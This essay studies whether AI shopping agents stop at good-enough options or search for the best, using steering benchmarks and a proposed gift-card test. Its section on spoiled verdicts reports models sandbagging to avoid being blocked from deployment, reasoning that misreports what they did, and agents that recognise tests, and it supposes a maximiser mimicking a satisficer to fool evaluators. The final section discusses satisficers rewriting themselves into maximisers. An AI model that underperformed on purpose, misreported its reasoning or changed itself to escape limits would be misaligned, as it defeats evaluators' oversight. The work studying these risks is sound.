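In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) wrote requests that each have a single right answer. A request might be for a laptop under $1,000 with the lowest possible weight and the longest possible battery life. Exactly one product meets every requirement and beats all the other qualifying products on every preference, so the agent never has to trade weight against battery life.

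One test used nine imitation marketplaces, for goods and services from groceries to holiday lets, and gave agents 52 tasks with about 70 products each. The agents searched, opened product pages and paid as a person would, using open-source software that lets a model operate a browser. Each task had two versions with the same products, prices and best answer. In the matched control, the marketplace was neutral. In the other version, it promoted certain products with eight common commercial methods, including sponsored slots, favourable rankings, discount badges and prices that initially left out part of the cost. All the information was true and available before purchase. The promoted products were chosen at random from all the products except the best one.

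Li and colleagues ran five models three times on every task in both versions. The agents bought the best product in 78.6 per cent of runs in the control and 17.3 per cent with steering. The table shows how often each model bought one of the six favoured products and a score for how well its purchases served the user. The best product scores 1, and a product that breaks a requirement scores 0.

| Model | Score, control | Score, steering | Bought a favourite, control | Bought a favourite, steering |
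|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.3, low reasoning effort | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.11 | 4.5% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1.3% | 52.6% |

In the control, without steering, Grok 4.3 usually found products that were at or near the best, even though they weren't placed at the top. It was therefore not position-locked, though an observer who saw only the steered version might think it was, since there it bought one of the six products at the top more than nine times out of ten.

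A satisficer also buys the best product if it comes early in the search. In the control, Li and colleagues used a default order that did not depend on which product was best, and every task included other products that met all the requirements. A satisficer who read down the list and took the first product that met them would find the best one at most about half the time. Such a strategy is therefore unlikely to explain scores like Kimi's.

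But agents could also sort and filter the results. Suppose an agent sorts the laptops from lightest to heaviest and takes the first that meets every requirement. The best laptop is lighter than every other qualifying one, so the agent makes the same choice as a maximiser even though it stops at the first good-enough option. The control can therefore exclude a satisficer who follows the displayed order, but not one who first puts the options in a useful order.

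The fall from 78.6 to 17.3 per cent also combines different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues tested each method of steering separately on the 20 tasks in their general shop. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at low effort fell from 100 per cent to 63 per cent with sponsored slots, 75 per cent with favourable rankings, and 83 per cent with late disclosure of the full price. The other five methods reduced it to between 90 and 98 per cent.

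Late disclosure can mislead an agent even if it doesn't stop searching early. The search results showed the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's page. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the same family, bought the product with the misleadingly low first price in 35 of 60 runs. An agent could make that mistake after comparing every price on the list. Li and colleagues also found 23 runs in which an agent saw the best product but rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged a crucial fact.

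### Page 1 of 88

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort in a larger version of the shop, which had 2,112 products over 88 pages. The model did five tasks, ten times each. In the control it bought the best product 90 per cent of the time, although that product was never on the first page of the default order. With steering, it stopped on page 1 in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

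A satisficer whose threshold was meeting the requirements would have made each of these 50 purchases. But the same model did very well in the control, where it had to go beyond the first page or use the filters and sorting. One explanation for both results is that the agent sorts or filters only when the first page offers nothing acceptable. Another is that it took the sponsored labels and badges as signs that the first page held the best products. A record of what the agent could see on page 1 of the control, and of when it used the sorting tools, would help decide between these explanations.

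A further experiment suggests that the agents did compare the few products they looked at. Li and colleagues used requests with two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only which one came first in the sentence. In 50 runs with each wording, GPT-5.6 Sol never found the best product or went beyond the third page. It bought the inspected product that was best on the first-named preference in 45 runs when preference A came first and in 41 when B did.

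A satisficer that only wants to meet the requirements would ignore the preferences, so the wording shouldn't affect its choice. These agents behaved more like the book buyers who visited a few shops and bought from the best of them. They stopped far too early, but seem to have maximised over what they had seen, using a priority the user never stated. An observer who knew only that they had missed the best product by stopping on an early page would probably have called them satisficers.

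### What promotion did besides being seen first

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a single product becomes more prominent. They took one product that wasn't the best and moved it from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top, leaving everything else unchanged. Over 60 runs in each condition, the results were:

| Position of the product | Runs in which the agent opened its page | Runs in which the agent bought it |
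|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 | 0 |
| Sponsored slot | 60 | 48 |

Early stopping alone doesn't explain this. With the product in its normal position, agents opened its page in 45 runs and never bought it. A satisficer with a fixed threshold would have bought it if it were good enough, so it must have fallen below the threshold, and moving it to a higher position wouldn't change that. The move also brought 15 extra visits, but even if every one led to a purchase, 33 purchases would remain unexplained.

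The agents may have treated prominence as a sign of quality, like the canteen customer who thinks the cook lists the best lunches first. That would be a poor inference from a sponsored slot, but a maximiser can make poor inferences. The slot was near the top and labelled as sponsored, so the experiment doesn't show whether its position or its label affected the agents' choices.

A looser kind of satisficing, in which the agent keeps looking after settling on a satisfactory product, might also fit the results. Some people did this in the eye-tracking experiment. Such an agent could open the test product later and reject it even though it was good enough, but would settle on the test product when it came first. To explain all 45 rejections, the agent must have found another acceptable product first every time. The order in which it opened the pages would show whether it had.

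Experiments on nudges often use a much smaller menu. In ABxLab, a shopping test by Cherep and colleagues, an agent chooses between two products while the experimenters change the products' features or add nudges. According to Li and colleagues, the test measures how much the probability of choosing each product shifts. This can show that a nudge affects the choice, but the shift by itself is little evidence of where the agent would stop searching in a larger shop, because an agent that opens both pages has searched the whole menu.

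### More reasoning and a check before buying

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate to work through a problem before acting. In the general shop, with steering on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7 per cent of runs at low effort and 90 per cent at high effort. The share of runs in which it bought a favoured product fell from 38.3 to 8.3 per cent. The older GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7 per cent at low effort to 50 per cent at medium, but did no better at high effort (48.3 per cent).

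More reasoning might have led the agents to look at more products, as a lower search cost would, or to judge the same products more accurately. The purchase rates are consistent with either effect. But in the larger shop, the same model, also set to high effort, failed in all 50 runs. The number of pages may explain the difference. If the smaller shop also showed 24 products per page, its 70 or so products would fill only three pages. An agent that gave up after three pages would then have seen nearly everything in the smaller shop, but only about 3 per cent of the larger one.

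Li and colleagues also tried to change when the agents stopped by adding two features to the software that runs them. Before browsing, the agent wrote down the user's requirements and preferences in a fixed format. Before buying, it could call a checking tool and was then asked to show, from the pages it had seen, that its search was complete and that no missing fact could change the choice. For comparison, they gave other agents similar advice in the prompt, including a warning not to buy just because they had found an acceptable product.

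| GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, larger shop with steering | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| Standard software | 0% |
| Advice in the prompt | 13.3% |
| Written requirements only | 6.7% |
| Checking tool only | 66.7% |
| Written requirements and checking tool | 80% |

Each new condition had only about 15 runs, but the differences are large. Most of the gain came from the checking tool, which is good evidence that stopping early caused many of the agents' failures. The agents even began to search more widely before they called the tool. Spending longer on the task wasn't enough by itself. Agents with only the advice in their prompt took 2.2 times as long as those with the standard software, close to the 2.6 times for agents with both additions, but improved much less.

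Weaker models benefited less from the two additions. Even with both, Qwen3.5-27B found the best product in only 4.2 per cent of runs in the smaller shop. After Li and colleagues trained it on examples of careful search by GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached 22.9 per cent.

Results like these may go out of date quickly. At low effort in the smaller shop with steering, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in a version from July 2026, bought it in just over half of its runs. The models in Bansal and colleagues' arrival test date from 2025 or earlier, so their first-proposal rates are weak evidence about newer models.

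The software around the model matters at least as much as the model itself. In the larger shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in none of its runs with one set of software and in four fifths of its runs with another. An observer watching a deployed agent from outside is therefore testing the model and its software together, and an update to either could change where the agent stops searching.

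## How can a deployed system be tested from its outputs alone?

A customer or regulator can usually see what a commercial AI agent chose, but not how it searched. An evaluator who can also set the menu can rule out most of the rival explanations by changing the order of the options, their values and the cost of looking at them. The test below is a proposal, not an established protocol, and combines manipulations from the experiments on people and on AI agents. Its predictions and probabilities follow from the definitions of the rival choosers, not from trials of real systems.

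Take options a, b and c again, worth 10, 8 and 3. Suppose they are gift cards that cost the user the same but carry $10, $8 and $3, and the user asks the agent to get one of them. The amount appears only on a card's own page. The agent reaches the pages one after another through a "next" button, so the evaluator controls the search order. (An evaluator who runs the website can also log which pages the agent opens, and such a log is better evidence than any choice. Someone who lists cards on another company's site has no log.)

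### Six explanations and their predictions

Six kinds of chooser could be behind the agent's purchases:

- a maximiser
- a maximiser with ties, which regards a and b as equally good and takes whichever comes first
- a satisficer with a fixed threshold of $6
- a searcher who weighs costs, whose threshold is currently also $6
- a position-locked chooser, which takes the first card
- a noisy maximiser, whose errors in judging the amounts have a standard deviation of $2

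The table gives each chooser's response to five manipulations. In the three middle columns, card b always comes first.

| Chooser | Shuffle a, b and c | Raise a to $13 | Add d, worth $30, at the end | Make each look cheaper | Show all amounts together and ask which is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | a every time | a, as before | d | a, as before | Correct |
| Maximiser with ties | a or b, whichever comes first | Switches from b to a | d | b, as before | Correct if the gap is noticeable |
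| Satisficer with a fixed threshold | a or b, whichever comes first | b, as before | b | b, as before | Correct |
| Searcher who weighs costs | a or b, whichever comes first | b, as before | b | Switches from b to a | Correct |
| Position-locked | The first card, even c | b, as before | b | b, as before | May name the first card |
| Noisy maximiser | Mostly a, sometimes b, in any order | a more often | d | No clear change | Correct except on close calls |

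No single column separates all six. Shuffling exposes the position-locked chooser, for example, but leaves three others with identical choices.

### Can the system recognise the best option?

The evaluator should begin by showing all the amounts together. A system that can't tell $10 from $8 when it sees both may take b for reasons unrelated to when it stops searching. The evaluator can ask outright for the highest amount, since this check tests whether the system can identify it, not whether it usually looks for it.

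Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) show why the check is needed in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a simulated shop where an agent sees all eight products on one screen, with no further pages to open. In some trials, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper product more than 63 per cent of the time and GPT-4o more than 25 per cent. Misses were much rarer with a 10 per cent discount. In other trials, one product had a rating 0.1 points higher than the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7 per cent of trials and GPT-4o in 71.7 per cent. These are older models, but newer ones may have trouble with other kinds of small differences.

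Order can affect an agent's choice even when all the options are in view. Allouah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight identical products about 37 per cent of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns. Strong position effects remained when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot. The evaluator should therefore shuffle the combined display as well. If order matters as much there as when the agent opens one page at a time, the order effect is not evidence that the agent stops early.

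### Twenty shuffled trials

Suppose the evaluator runs 20 trials, shuffles a, b and c afresh for each, and counts how often the system takes a. A score of 16 or more counts as maximising. The satisficer takes a only when it comes before b, which happens half the time, so its chance of passing is

P(16 or more) = (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.006.

A maximiser that errs in 5 per cent of trials passes with probability 0.997. With a pass mark of 15, about 2 per cent of satisficers would pass, and with a pass mark of 18, about 8 per cent of these maximisers would fail. A satisficer that also accepts c chooses a in only a third of trials, so it is even less likely to pass.

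We can't tell from the count what kind of chooser has failed. The noisy maximiser takes *a* in about 76 per cent of trials and passes less than half the time. A satisficer whose threshold varies, so that it rejects *b* half the time when it sees *b* first, takes *a* in 75 per cent of trials.

The evaluator can separate these two by looking at when they take b. The wobbling satisficer never takes b when a comes first, whereas the noisy maximiser takes it equally often in either order. Suppose b comes before a in ten of the 20 trials, and the system takes b five times, always in those ten. If order made no difference, the chance of all five falling in those ten trials would be 1.6 per cent.

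Random shuffles use some orders more than others, so card c, which is included to detect a chooser that always picks the same position, may rarely come first. With 24 trials, the evaluator can instead use each of the six orders four times. A satisficer that makes no errors will then choose card a exactly 12 times.

### Improvements that a satisficer never sees

To distinguish a maximiser with ties from a satisficer, the evaluator puts b first and raises a from $10 to $13, showing the new amount only on a's page. As in the earlier tests with lists, only the maximiser detects the improvement and switches to a.

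The system must be able to detect the improvement. If it still treats the $13 and $8 cards as equally good when shown both, a failure to switch is uninformative. The noisy maximiser also responds to the improvement, choosing option a in about 96 per cent of trials instead of 76, but 20 trials may be too few to measure that increase well.

The test gives a clearer answer when a far better option is at the end of the list, as in (b, a, c, d) with b worth $8 and d worth $30. The noisy maximiser would choose b over d only if its errors favoured b by at least $22, which would happen less than once in a trillion trials. The biased holder from the earlier experiments with lists, who exchanges a card only for one worth over $4 more, would also end up with d. A system that keeps taking b has therefore almost certainly given d no weight.

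The same list can also reveal a chooser that isn't in the table. Most of the online book buyers seemed to decide in advance how many shops to visit. Similarly, an agent that always opens two pages and keeps the better card would take option a from this list.

An agent might open d's page and reject the offer as a mistake or a fraud because it is a $30 card at the price of an $8 one. The evaluator can check for this by putting d first, where every chooser in the table should take it, except one that occasionally slips.

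### Changing the cost of a look

Changing the cost of each look can show whether an agent's threshold is fixed or responds to costs, as it can with people. Suppose the agent knows that amounts on new cards follow the exponential distribution used earlier. The optimal threshold is then $6 when each look costs 89 cents and $9.20 when it costs 40 cents. If the cost is cut from 89 to 40 cents, an agent that weighs costs should pass over b and take a.

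Telling an AI agent in the prompt that its steps are limited isn't enough to make it stop searching when the evidence warrants it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that look up information with a search tool, including cases in which the tool keeps failing. Using mainly models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it examined whether the agents failed to stop because they didn't know that their steps were limited, didn't know that an unanswered question would count as wrong, or lost count of the useless results. Supplying the missing information changed when the agents stopped, but they still didn't stop in response to the evidence.

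The agents could act on a useless result in other ways. When the researchers added a second search tool, described as slower and costlier, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result if the main tool failed throughout. A system that ignores a stated cost may therefore have a fixed threshold, or it may not connect that cost with the decision to stop.

To reduce this doubt, the evaluator can deduct a real fee from a budget that the agent has to manage, and include one fee, $12 a page, that is so high that every further look would lose money. At that fee, a searcher who weighs costs should take c from the list (c, b, a), while the fixed-threshold satisficer would still go on to b.

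Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, measured thresholds directly. They told language models to imagine being an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. A worker who accepts keeps that wage permanently, and each day the whole process has a fixed chance of ending. They varied the wage and recorded only whether the model accepted.

Models sometimes apply a threshold inconsistently, so the researchers fitted a step function with three parameters: the threshold, the chance of accepting below it and the chance of accepting above it. They counted a threshold as real only if the step function explained the answers better than a single acceptance rate did, and if the model accepted less than half the time below the threshold and more than half the time above it. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight models in this test, had such a threshold in nearly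 every scenario. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost everything.

In theory, a worker who weighs costs should accept a lower wage when the process is more likely to end soon, because there is less time to benefit from a better one. The thresholds of all eight models rose with the average offer, and those of six rose with the benefit. But the chance of the process ending had no clear effect in seven models, and in the eighth, OLMo 2, the threshold rose when it should have fallen. The thresholds also tended to be too low. To justify them, a worker would on average have to value tomorrow's income at between 20 and 80 per cent of today's, although the job-search prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income. This looks more like a rule of thumb tied to the wages in the prompt than a calculation of what waiting is worth. The evidence covers only fairly small models whose weights anyone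 can download.

### Why the two verdicts are unequal

Suppose a system takes a or b according to which comes first, never takes c, keeps b when a improves or d appears, and names the best card when it sees all the amounts. The evaluator can conclude that it is satisficing, given these assumptions:

- It goes through the pages in the order set by the evaluator.
- It prefers more money to less.
- It doesn't treat an early position as a sign of quality.
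- It isn't imitating a satisficer.

No similar list can show that a system maximises, because a satisficer with a threshold of $9 would also pass. Passing shows only that any threshold the system has is above $8, the value of the second-best card. Replacing b with a card worth $9.50 would raise this lower limit to $9.50, and the evaluator can keep narrowing the gap between the two best cards until the system can no longer distinguish their values.

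The lower limit also depends on how good the options are. A system with a threshold of $15 would pass a test with $10 and $8 cards, then take whichever came first from a menu of $20 and $30 cards. The evaluator should therefore include options as good as the best the system will meet in use. If the threshold is above the second-best option on every menu the system meets, the user always gets the best option, so the remaining uncertainty matters little in practice.

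The number of trials also limits what the test can show. A system that chooses option a in all 20 trials could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, choose something else in up to about 14 per cent of shuffles.

### What can spoil a verdict

The wording of the prompt may decide the result. An evaluator who asks for "the best card" may make the system search more thoroughly than it does for real users, and one who asks for a card that is "good enough" has supplied the threshold. In their standard prompt, Allouah and colleagues told agents to examine the entire screenshot and explain how each product performed, which is close to telling them to maximise. To learn about ordinary use, an evaluator should copy the wording of ordinary requests, then try other wordings to see how far the result depends on them.

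A system's choices can depend a great deal on how the task is presented. Cook and colleagues presented the same decision as a job search and as the sale of a financial asset. The job-search version raised Mistral Small 3.1's threshold by about 42 from a baseline of about 188, and lowered Phi 4's by about 21 from a baseline of 220. In a simulated shop, telling agents to ignore products' positions made little difference, but telling them that the user was sensitive to price made them respond more strongly to price.

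A test result also cannot be assumed to hold after the model is updated, or for a related model. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of products to the top row. In the hotel bookings that Kireyev studied, an extra point of review score was worth almost five times as much to GPT-5.4 Nano as to GPT-5.4. The evaluator should record the model version and repeat at least part of the test after every update.

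The figure of 0.006 for a satisficer assumes 20 independent trials. Suppose the system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the evaluator shuffles the cards only five times and submits each order four times. The 20 answers then contain only five separate observations, and the satisficer passes if a comes before b in at least four of the five orders, which has a probability of 19 per cent. Kireyev avoided exact repeats by drawing a new price, room type and other details each time a pair of hotels appeared. Memory can also make trials dependent, since an agent that remembers finding a $30 card at the end of one list may search the next list to the end.

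Asking the system how it chose may give a wrong answer, because its written reasoning may misreport the search. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in test questions and found that reasoning models that used the hints usually didn't mention them. Even an accurate judgement may not show what the system will do. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* reports that agents rarely turned their own judgements of the evidence into decisions to stop. So an agent may correctly say that b is good enough and still open the next page, or say that it compared every card when it opened only one.

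A system might also underperform on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model had deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. A crude attempt to look unambitious would be easy to spot here, because a system that always took the second-best card would take b even when a came first. But a maximiser that understood the test could copy a satisficer's choices exactly, and no record of choices would expose it. It would have the strongest incentive to do so if evaluators treated satisficing as a sign of safety.

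Finally, a system may behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers at Anthropic and at the UK government's AI Security Institute report that more capable models do this more often. The job-search experiment had a related problem: many of the models immediately recognised the scenario as a standard one from economics and might have been recalling the textbook answer, so Cook and colleagues rewrote it as a trading problem. Three gift cards on an otherwise empty site would look like a test to almost anyone. Altering a few listings among many ordinary ones would be more convincing, and the evaluator could compare the results with purchases made for real users.

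### What a finding of satisficing doesn't promise

People concerned with AI safety have sometimes hoped that satisficers would be safer than maximisers, because an agent that stops at good enough has less reason to pursue its goal to extremes. Stuart Armstrong challenged this hope in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target, regardless of how it searches. If the target is nine paperclips, a 90 per cent chance of having made ten is enough.

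Let U be the agent's utility. Armstrong argues that

E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists],

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it could therefore also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting that maximiser carry out the plan. For a system that can easily rewrite itself, this may be simpler than carrying out a complicated plan as a satisficer.

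Readers objected, among other things, that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. This doesn't show that a satisficer would prefer to change when both options meet the target. *Reflective stability*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the more modest claim that a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximiser. This is still concerning because it means the satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser.

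Another reader gave a case in which the change is necessary. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5 on average. As a maximiser she would refuse them and could expect nine, which meets her target. A further reply was that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, since she could plan to refuse the nine.

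Other readers thought that Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. One proposed an agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips, which would gain nothing from becoming a maximiser without such a limit. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser and would have reason to go to great lengths to make ever more certain that it had its nine paperclips. He and this reader eventually agreed that their remaining dispute was about words.

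Another definition counted the resources used in optimising, so the agent stops when further improvement isn't worth the resources it would take. Such an agent has a reason not to become a maximiser that ignores resource use. But that reason is weaker when optimising takes few resources, as it may for a fast computer.

One reader defined a satisficer by how it searches, as the test above does, and pointed out that its choice then depends on the order in which it considers its options. Such an agent would turn itself into a maximiser if it thought of doing so before it found another acceptable plan.

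In March 2015, Armstrong argued that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could simply press the button, or it could first turn itself into a maximiser or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Each course meets the target, so an agent that cares only about the target has no reason to choose one over another. A commenter objected that an agent would do these extra things only if it gained something from them. This objection is fair for an agent that prefers less effort, but an agent defined only by a threshold has no such preference.

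Armstrong concluded that designers have to deliberately add any restraint they want. In the discussion of his *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), a reader suggested an agent that pursues its own goal while avoiding anything that would affect what other agents care about. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described an agent that wants to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. This agent doesn't immediately want to become a maximiser, but it is odd in other ways and may prefer not to learn certain facts.

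In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the worry to many other decision procedures, proving that a procedure can tend to seek power, for example by keeping its options open, without being even approximately optimal. It only needs to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. Turner counts satisficers as retargetable. Critics dispute whether such theorems establish the kind of power-seeking that would lead to a catastrophe, but the result undermines the idea that falling short of maximising is a safeguard in itself.

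Stopping at the $8 card shows that an agent leaves money behind when a good-enough card comes first, but not that it would limit its spending, avoid side effects or leave its own software alone. The test included no choices about those things, and an agent with a dollar threshold could still do none of them. If the agent can later write and run programs, it may meet a request by setting another program to find the best card on the internet, because that was the first acceptable plan it considered.
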